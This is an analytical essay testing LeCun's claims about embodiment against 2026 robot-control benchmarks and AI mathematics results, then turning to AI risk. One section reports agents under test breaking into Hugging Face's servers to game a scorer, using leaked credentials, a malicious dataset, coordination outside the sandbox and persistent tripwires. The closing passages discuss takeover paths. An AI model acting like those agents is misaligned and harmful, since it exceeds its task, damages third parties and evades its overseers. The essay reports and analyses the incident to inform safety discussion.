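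In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) also gave Astra demonstrations and got 26.9%. So the scores largely agree, and most of the difference between 22% and 82% comes from letting the robot keep trying. Benefiting from more tries is a real ability, since a robot that can't tell what went wrong gains little from them. It is less useful outside a simulator, where a failed first try may break the object the robot is handling.

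### With and without a specialised model

The robotics company Galbot tested Astra alone and together with π0.5. When the two work together, π0.5 proposes a short sequence of movements, and Astra accepts it or substitutes its own. The results below come from the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Each row covers 50 simulated attempts per system, or 25 for the household tasks outside π0.5's training. The RoboDojo result for π0.5 alone is instead a published figure.

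| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten mostly simple tasks with one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Household tasks in π0.5's training | 32% | 22% | 40% |
| Household tasks not in π0.5's training | 4% | 56% | 36% |
| Ten tasks with human-like hands (average score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The two rows of household tasks are the most informative. π0.5 does better than Astra on tasks it was trained on but rarely succeeds on new combinations, where Astra alone does best. This is roughly what we would expect if Astra's strength is choosing what to do and π0.5's is carrying out the movements. In the RoboDojo partnership, π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements.

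Astra was much worse at moving an object within the robot's fingers. The Galbot team started with a block already in the robot's hand and asked Astra to keep turning it at a set speed. Astra never dropped the block in five attempts, but it kept up with the target only 4% of the time, compared with 64% for a small model trained for this one task. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go while others hold on, and Astra mostly kept holding on.

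It also couldn't walk when it had to work out the movements of the whole body, which took 1,625 numbers for every half-second. In five attempts at one obstacle course, it fell once, made almost no progress three times, and finally stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres short. A specialised system finished the course in 13 seconds.

Some failures look more like poor foresight than clumsiness. Zhou and colleagues describe Astra opening a drawer to put a bowl inside, but the open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl. They then built 36 simulated problems in which the goal is obvious but the movement isn't, such as getting a long bar through a narrow gap. Astra solved four of them, and half after seeing demonstrations, but it never managed to put a package in a drawer and close the drawer.

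The same group tested touch, which Brooks considers essential. On five simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 30% when it also saw pictures from touch sensors. Astra succeeded 50% of the time when the software wrote out the measured forces as text. Brooks argued that robots can't learn touch without a large archive of recordings, but Astra apparently got some use out of touch information given as text.

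### Tests on physical arms

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models on the same pair of real robot arms. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen, with 20 attempts at each task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Scores include credit for partial progress; for example, getting two of three objects into a safe scores 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, a negligible 0.13 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

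In the stacking task, the better models differed from the rest in how they checked their grip. The bowls were too wide to grip except by the thin side wall, and the sensor gave much the same reading whether the gripper held the wall or nothing. The better models lifted the bowl to check. The weaker ones often responded as if they had missed, letting go and trying again. All five of the better models stacked the bowls at least 70% of the time, and none of the others did so more than 25% of the time.

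When the better models failed, they had often done something they couldn't undo, such as squeezing the pen's cap so that it shot out of reach.

According to Leet and colleagues, the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. It can double only once more before it reaches 100%, so the trend is of little use for predicting next year's scores. GPT-6 Astra also graded the video of every attempt, including its own, which is a weakness. But progress was similarly fast on other tests. On XDOF's Ember-0, the average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months.

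Results for Astra on real robots vary a lot with the task. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) let Astra give targets or write programs, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their real-robot tests because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Zhou and colleagues gave it five attempts at each of five tasks, first without an example and then after one demonstration of a similar task.

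| Task | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block and put it elsewhere | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pick up a mango with a peach in the way | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a cup with little room to spare | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour the contents of a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The mango was too long for the gripper, so the robot had to turn its hand and grasp the short side. It seems to have got that idea from the demonstration. However, when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra single demonstrations in simulation, its success rate fell from 23% to 18% with pictures and to 13% with text. The two groups used different tasks and software, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

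SenseTime's report covers eight kinds of real robot and reaches a similar conclusion. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but poor at handling soft objects, making precise contact and completing long tasks. It could no longer make up for mistakes by taking ten times as many steps, because the extra movement was unsafe or strained the machinery.

### The laundry and the dishwasher

In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tried language models on real robot arms in its laboratory. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which the models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. Each model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and can keep only the notes and programs it writes. It then faces ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and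 layouts.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra made no mistakes playing tunes on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal.

The models did badly at household chores. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into the dishwasher. No attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. LeCun has used a ten-year-old filling the dishwasher as his example since 2024, and these results support that choice.

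### Minutes and dollars

Even when language models succeed at controlling robots, they are extremely slow. The Galbot team's 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulated robot was paused for nearly three hours while the model generated its responses.

| Task | Model | Time | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 51 minutes | $24.14 |
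| One stage of a task, real arms | GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 1.1 minutes | $4.51 |
| One stage of a task, real arms | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 minutes | $0.38 |
| One RoboDojo attempt, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 28 minutes | not reported |

The first row comes from Jia and colleagues, the next two from Leet and colleagues, and the last from Zhou and colleagues. A person can fold a towel in about ten seconds, which costs six cents at $20 an hour. Astra was about 300 times slower and 400 times more expensive, not counting the cost of the robot. Jia and colleagues later more than halved the times and costs on the tasks they repeated, but folding a towel was still very expensive.

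Harder tasks cost more per success because the model fails more often, and failed attempts also cost money. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, estimates that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot version of RoboDojo. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

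The costs aren't always so high. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra on simulated tasks that require the robot to remember something it saw earlier. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, at $0.39 per attempt. People scored 90.5%, but they used simpler controls, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The simulator also paused while Astra was reasoning, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue.

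### Where the skill comes from

Roboticists disagree about how much of robot control language models will take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything", because it is slow and reacts badly to sudden changes. It is also too big to run on the robot, so the robot could not function without an internet connection.

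How Astra acquired the skill matters more for LeCun's argument. The skill may have come from general training. A model that learns to read pictures, write programs and build 3D objects has to learn a good deal about space, and it may use that knowledge to control a gripper. A more sceptical explanation is that the developers trained their models on robot data without saying so, in which case the results show only that robot training works.

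Playground found that, among 21 language models, those that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher on robot control than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 points higher. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground believes that developers have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't confirm this.

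If that is right, the first results, despite their lower scores, are better evidence for the language-first side than the latest ones, because robot control still looked like a by-product of general ability in September, while developers may have been aiming for it by November. But OpenAI has robotics staff, so it could have trained the first Astra on robot data too.

### What remains of the insufficiency claim

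The more modest part of the claim, that fluency doesn't prove physical understanding, has held up well. GPT-5.5 writes fluent English but succeeded at less than 1% of RoboDojo tasks.

The strong half of the claim, that this kind of training can't produce physical understanding, now looks doubtful. Astra can look at an unfamiliar table, judge distances to within a few centimetres, pick up the right object and notice when it has missed. It is hard to describe this without granting Astra some understanding of the physical world. The claim would still be doubtful if Astra had undisclosed robot training, because language-first AI has always included adding vision and action to a base that learned from text. Such training would only show that the base needed more additions than its supporters thought.

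LeCun said in October that no robot does a task without training for it, which also needs qualifying. Astra put the block in the specified place five times out of five, though as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it had never trained to put that block there.

LeCun's narrower claim, that a language model could supply the upper levels of a plan but not the lowest ones, such as the muscle commands for standing up, has held up better. Astra chooses where the gripper goes and leaves the joints to other software. In SenseTime's report, it did worse when it had to set the joint angles itself. Astra failed at walking and at turning a block in its fingers, where the difficulty is the movement itself and there is no convenient target to name. But LeCun put the limit at a lower level of the plan than most people would have guessed, and picking up scissors turned out to be above it.

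His claim about training on text alone is still untested, because Astra also learned from pictures and OpenAI may have trained it on robot recordings. It would be much better to test whether a model with a published training set and no robot data can pick up the scissors.

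## Whether animal-level abilities must come first

Children learn to handle objects before they learn to write, whereas language models learned to write first. According to the order claim, a machine can't reach general intelligence until it has the abilities that people share with other animals. Robot tests can't settle this by themselves, because a machine that writes well but can't load a washing machine may lack a foundation that general intelligence requires, or it may only lack a skill that it could learn later.

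### The case for starting with animals

As far as anyone knows, general intelligence has appeared only once, and it came late. Animals saw, moved and hunted for hundreds of millions of years before any of them spoke. Children follow a similar sequence, since they have expectations about solid objects months before they say their first words.

A better version of the argument explains why animal-level abilities would have to come first. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones. For example, people say that prices go up, theories have foundations and deadlines approach. If "up" gets its meaning from climbing and lifting, a machine that has done neither may use the word correctly without knowing what it means.

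In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. A dictionary defines words with other words, so a reader who knew none of them could look them up forever without learning what any of them meant. At least some words must get their meaning from something outside language. For people, this is presumably what they see, touch and do.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, argues that AI should start with animal-level abilities. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language was "just a small veneer on the surface".

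Sutton thinks the basic kinds of learning are predicting what will happen and trying things to see what works, and that people share both with squirrels. Nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes. A language model learns what a person would say next, which he thinks is different from learning what the world will do next. Patel replied that human success depends on knowledge passed down through culture. He argued that a lone hunter in the Arctic could not work out how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, and that people, unlike squirrels, have reached the moon. Sutton agreed about the hunting, but called such knowledge a small addition to trial and error.

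Sutton has since given language more credit. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put fluent language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". By then he and Javed, his former student, had founded the company Oak Lab to build machines that learn from their own experience, so he too has a stake in the argument.

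The percentage doesn't measure anything, and even if it did, it wouldn't show that animal-level abilities must come first. If a squirrel has three-quarters of what makes up human intelligence, the last quarter accounts for nearly everything that people do and squirrels don't. The size of each part also doesn't determine which one an engineer has to build first.

Sutton doesn't say that animal-level abilities must come first. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't, in principle, have to be bad. He objects that researchers who start there become attached to it, and methods that learn from experience then overtake them. He told Sequoia Capital that animals are a source of inspiration but not a constraint. So he, like LeCun, defends starting with animal-level abilities mainly as a research strategy.

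### When the earlier ability is missing

The order in which abilities develop doesn't show that later ones depend on earlier ones. Babies get teeth before they speak in sentences, but grammar doesn't depend on teeth. To show dependence, researchers need cases where the earlier ability is missing.

Children with the more severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never walk, but they usually learn to talk and reason normally. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason. So neither skilled movement nor sight can be essential to human thought.

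But these children still perceive and act. A child who can't crawl can look at a toy until an adult fetches it, and each time this works she learns that her action changed the world. In another example, Javed describes people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. He uses this to show how much an adult brain can still learn, but it also shows that one source of information about the body can stand in for another.

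These cases rule out the idea that thought requires good hands or any particular sense, but not the weaker idea that a mind needs some way to act and to perceive the results. All these people inherited a human brain, which evolved in bodies that moved, so their cases can't show how well a mind without that ancestry would do.

### Ghosts and zebras

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered Sutton within days of the interview. Karpathy (2025) points out in *Animals vs Ghosts* that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It wouldn't learn to run that quickly if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner does. Evolution must have supplied most of the ability before the zebra was born, so animals are poor evidence that a machine could learn everything from its own experience.

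Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to predict documents from the internet. This gives the network's billions of adjustable numbers a useful starting point before any training by trial and error. Karpathy calls the prediction stage "our crappy evolution". He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from what people have written, and suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

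In *The space of minds*, Karpathy gives a reason to expect animals and language models to be good at different things. An animal has to feed itself, avoid predators and get on with its own kind, and failing at any of these can kill it, so evolution favours broad ability. A language model stays in use even if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Its developers train it to imitate text, complete rewarded tasks and please users, so its abilities are uneven.

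This is a good answer to the claim that every mind must resemble an animal's, but it also supports a concern on LeCun's side. If breadth comes from having to survive, ghosts may stay weak wherever nobody has trained them. In the same month, Karpathy said general intelligence was at least a decade away (Fortune, 2025). He also said, in an interview that Simon Willison quotes, that developers should make their models a bit more animal-like over time.

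The comparison with planes has limits. A plane crosses an ocean faster than any bird but can't land on a branch, so whether it has mastered flight depends on whether mastery includes landing on branches.

So far, language models have been acquiring some animal skills after language. In November 2026, they ranked first and second on Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed only to control robots. On precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, the leader's odds of success against rivals rose 21-fold in three months. The models are still bad at many of these tasks, but if starting with language made physical skill unreachable, the specialised systems should have stayed ahead.

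### Grounding without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, January 2026) is the most direct attack on the claim that animal-level abilities must come first. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California, not Arvind Narayanan, who criticised Moravec's paradox the same month.) Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as having a place in physical space, and grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to something outside the symbols. A body provides grounding, but they argue that other things can too.

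They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and go through them one at a time.

| Property | Does it need grounding? | How a machine without a body could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because the agent must rank some outcomes above others | People or software rate its results |
| Prediction | No | It learns patterns in data, as language models do |
| Understanding cause and effect | Yes | It acts in a digital environment with fixed rules and sees what changes |
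| Learning from experience | Yes | It uses trial and error in such an environment |

None of the four needs a body, so intelligence doesn't either. Ma and Narayanan imagine, for example, a language model that operates on the internet, writes its own tools, and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or small programs, see which earned most, and do more of that.

The argument is valid, but it depends on a very loose definition of intelligence. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, arguably has all four properties. It aims to win, predicts how games will go, learns what its moves lead to, and improves with practice, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan say their four properties satisfy five established definitions of intelligence. But one of these, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires achieving goals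 "in a wide range of environments", and the physical world is an important environment to leave out.

They reply to a similar objection, that physical intuition needs a body, by saying that an agent in a digital world doesn't need physical intuition. That is true of the agent they imagine, although it relies partly on the body of a human helper, who moves the money and gets past websites that block bots. Office managers also rely on other people in this way, and people don't consider them less intelligent for it.

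Ma and Narayanan reject the claim that animal-level abilities logically have to come first, but they partly agree with it as a forecast. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in machines with bodies, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build, and they concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. Their position is close to that of LeCun, who has said that grounding might come from a simulated world.

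### The mathematics of 2026

Within months, AI results in mathematics seriously tested the forecast, because mathematics is about as abstract as thought gets. In May 2026 an OpenAI language model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Williams counts 706 significant results, while *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives the number of manuscripts as 722.

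Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a function that starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Not long before, the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

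Five days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis published the test in which no language model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine. Yet *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), a mathematician's commentary, suggests that AI has now overtaken people in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. The contrast is a sharp example of Moravec's paradox, though the models weren't quite the same. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude.

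If the order claim covers all abstract thought, these results come close to refuting it, because the mathematics seems to have come before the animal-level abilities. A defender could say that the models already had some kind of animal base, since the newest ones can judge distances and keep track of objects. But in May, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős conjecture, the company's GPT-5.5 still failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games about objects, though poor memory explains part of that failure and the two results may come from different models.

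The better defence is that language models rely on the animal-level abilities of the people they learned from. They mimic "things that have a model of the world: people", as Sutton told Patel. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, the mathematicians whose work the models learned from built their concepts on bodily experience, and the models received the finished concepts without having to repeat that experience. This may well be true, but it would mean that the models didn't need the experience themselves, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need fingers even though people probably first counted on theirs.

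Others conclude that mathematics is a special case. Sutton gave the clearest reason before most of these results: in mathematics and in Go, the rules determine exactly what each step leads to. In LeCun's equation, this means people give the machine the function f and it only has to plan, whereas in the physical world it has to learn f first. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he knew of no AI system that learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed there might be an odd counterexample. Javed narrowed this claim to systems that find their own abstractions.

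Sutton's original version of the claim was already doubtful, because V-JEPA 2 had learned a model from video and used it to move cups. V-JEPA 2 doesn't count against Javed's version, because it looked only one short movement ahead. GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with either version, because it wrote its own model of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game and planned with it. Discovering the rules is different from being given them, but machines have begun to do it, at least in games played on a grid.

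Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, adds that the proof relied on resources that other fields lack, including Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. Alpöge also guided the work for months, and Marcus argues that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed that guidance. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little else.

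The points about mathlib and guidance are fair, but the comparison with Deep Blue is much weaker. The system used special-purpose tools, Lean and its library, but isn't limited to one purpose itself. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and steer robot arms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Laundry can be tested, since software can easily check whether a sock is in the drum, as the Artificial Analysis simulator does. So the lack of a clear right answer can't be what makes laundry hard.

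A better explanation is that proofs are easier to practice than laundry. A computer can check a huge number of attempted proofs, and a failed one breaks nothing. Practice with real laundry is slow, and simulators represent cloth poorly. The models in this test had only five practice attempts at each task, so their failure is weak evidence about what thousands of attempts would achieve.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to interpret in Ma and Narayanan's terms. The model had no body, but its steps could be right or wrong by a standard outside its own text. Lean checked whether each step followed, and this gave the model feedback as consistent as that of the physical world.

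Mathematics is therefore one kind of abstract thought that a machine can do without animal-level skill. It is less clear whether there are others. Williams raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding planning would test the order claim better than laundry, because it takes no dexterity but does require foreseeing physical and social problems, such as rain ruining paper lanterns or two relatives arguing if they sit together. If models kept failing at such work however much they trained, the lack of an animal base would be a plausible reason. If they became good at it while their robot hands stayed clumsy, the order claim would apply to very little.

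### What counts as general intelligence

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports.

LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence" altogether. He has argued for years that human intelligence is specialised in ways that people fail to notice, and his company's name stands for "advanced machine intelligence". He has a point, but it weakens the claim that animal-level abilities must come first. If the human mind is a collection of specialised abilities, there is less reason to assume that all the others depend on one group of them.

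A single machine with the combined record of the best language models of November 2026 could prove the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance and finish unfamiliar grid games in fewer moves than people need, but it could not put away the laundry.

| What the definition covers | Is this machine generally intelligent? | Where animal-level abilities come in |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks only | Arguably, if it is also good at open-ended work | Skilled hands don't matter, though everyday physical understanding might |
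| Most economically valuable work | Not yet | Cooking, nursing and building need them |
| Everything people do | No | They are part of the definition |

Brockman's belief is easiest to defend under the first definition. Even then, the machine would have to do well at problems whose solutions no program can check. Sutton would also object that the machine's network stops learning once training ends. The machine can take notes, but he thinks a mind has to keep changing.

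The second definition resembles the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether a machine qualifies depends heavily on how "most" is measured. A machine that did every desk job and no manual ones might qualify if the measure were total wages but not if it were the number of workers. The machine that Ma and Narayanan imagine earning money online would be useful long before it met either standard.

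Laundry is decisive only under the third definition. That definition is a reasonable standard for a robot meant to replace human labour, but an odd one for intelligence, since a person with paralysed hands can't load a washing machine either. Sutton prefers the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the *computational* part of the ability to achieve goals. Under that definition, choosing the wrong finger movements should count against a machine, but having a weak gripper shouldn't. To find out which of these caused a failure, someone could have a person operate the same simulated three-fingered hands by remote control and see whether they can get the socks into the drum.

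Even the broadest definition of the goal, which includes animal-level abilities, doesn't show that they must come first, because a machine could acquire them last. For LeCun to be right about the order, other abilities would have to stall until the animal-level ones are in place, and mathematics and programming didn't stall in 2026.

The advice about research strategy is harder to refute. Sutton may be right that companies which start from human text will defend that approach for too long, and that a machine which began with a squirrel's abilities would eventually overtake theirs. We can't rule this out because language models have succeeded, since nobody knows how far the other approach would have got with the same money. But someone would have to build that machine to show that he is right, and so far the systems that began with text are ahead in mathematics and, on Playground's index,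 in robot control.

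## What the argument implies for timing and danger

LeCun also uses the comparison with animals to reassure people. In October 2024, Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and he called this "complete B.S." Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024) reprints parts of the interview. LeCun said that cats remember things, reason a little, make plans and have some internal picture of how the world works, and that the leading AI systems did none of this. He said that researchers were on the wrong track, but not that superintelligent AI was impossible.

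LeCun was just as calm two years later, when he spoke to Forlini (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline is slightly misleading because it combines two remarks. In the article, he has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other systems, and isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports the remarks the same way. The distinction matters because the incidents have already happened, so we can check his view of them against evidence. In Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover on the grounds that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity.

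### The missing premise

As an argument, the step from cats to safety looks like this:

1. Today's AI lacks the physical understanding and planning that a cat has.
2. Nobody will supply these abilities soon.
3. Without them, AI can't do serious harm or have a large effect on the economy.
4. Advanced AI is therefore distant, and today's AI is not dangerous.

LeCun doesn't state premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it. The premise is doubtful on its face, since the WannaCry computer worm disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 without any understanding of objects.

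The economic half of the premise was already false when LeCun gave the 2024 interview, because AI systems that he considered less intelligent than a cat were making a great deal of money. He told Mims how important AI had become to Meta, where it translated text, moderated content and had helped to make the company worth about $1.5 trillion.

LeCun has other reasons for confidence, including that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. He also attacks the people giving the warnings. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "completely deluded", and in May he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" because they make some teenagers depressed, as Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports. He may be right about the teenagers, but that doesn't show the warnings are false.

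### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation group METR, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main account of what the agents did.

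The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could get in through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where an agent could leave a message for the others by creating a folder. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

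Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. As far as the investigators know, an agent could have passed just by submitting it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool it.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how the scoring worked. The next day they uploaded a malicious dataset that made the site's server give out unrelated data. They soon ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and moved deeper into its systems. About 700 agents took part.

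All of this required planning but no physical skill. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others set up tripwires, programs that would send information about the scorer to the board after the agents that set them had stopped running. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. This is closer to Henrich and Muthukrishna's collective brain than to a single clever cat, and Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone. The agents were also badly wrong about their situation, because the check they were trying to defeat didn't exist.

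LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right that the sandboxes were leaky, because the software store wasn't built to stop its users from communicating. But nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

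LeCun also called such incidents "totally preventable". That may be true, but the break-in still happened, and AI systems need well-designed sandboxes because they can break into other people's servers, which a cat can't do. He argued similarly in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, but jets are safe because engineers take the danger seriously. Kahn (2026) concluded in Fortune that the incident should make every company rethink how it secures AI agents, and LeCun might well agree.

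The break-in is enough to refute premise 3 for harm short of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that AI can cause a catastrophe. The agents broke in to get a passing score, and the investigation did not cover how much of Hugging Face's system they compromised. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these AI agents had misled them, as Platformer points out. A sceptic about language models doesn't need to accept premise 3. Marcus, who has doubted language models for as long as LeCun has, rejects predictions of extinction by 2030 but writes that AI is already causing harm (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

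GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack, did badly that month on ARC-AGI-3's grid games in the standard setup. A model can evidently be poor at games about objects and still help with a hack. But Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model was an internal one.

### What the agents still needed people for

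The way the attack ended supports LeCun. Many of the agents' runs stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. The stopped runs included all the coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The company cut off the remaining agents the next day. The agents had also spread beyond OpenAI's systems, into a sandbox rented by a customer of another cloud company, but every computer they used belonged to people who could turn it off.

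Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had already proposed a milestone that accounts for this dependence. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that, with its factories, mines, chip plants and robots, could survive and grow if a plague killed all humans. The robots of November 2026 couldn't get laundry into a washing machine and are far from able to run a chip plant.

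*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* builds on Cotra's idea. For now, an AI would have to act through people to do most of the physical harm it could do, and the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. An AI that harmed the people who maintain its hardware would also undermine its own survival. This supports LeCun's conclusion much better than the comparison with cats does, because it explains why the missing physical abilities matter.

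An AI's dependence on human hands makes a lasting takeover harder, but it is much less of a barrier to serious damage. An AI might shut down a power grid without being able to rebuild it. Dependence also deters only a system that puts its own survival first and correctly predicts what will happen to it. In July, some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own runs because the results would help the others. An AI that needs human hands can also try to hire or deceive people, who may not know what they are helping with.

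Platformer reports Cotra's personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. It is unclear what the percentage measures. If a lasting takeover requires self-sufficiency, nearly all the physical work remains to be done. Her concern makes more sense as a claim about the early stages, in which agents would gain control of an AI company's own computers without needing robots.

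### Research first, robots later

Even if AI's lack of physical ability keeps people safe, that protection may not last long. If AI takes over much of AI research, it could speed up work on robot control too, and physical abilities would then arrive late but quickly. Computer vision improved suddenly after 2012, which is one reason Arvind Narayanan warns that Moravec's paradox can give false comfort.

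The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo takes this argument furthest. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes superintelligent AI in a data centre steering today's robots as they weld and build. As an intermediate step, it could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. People already have excellent hands, so an AI that only had to tell them what to do would not need a robot that could match a cat.

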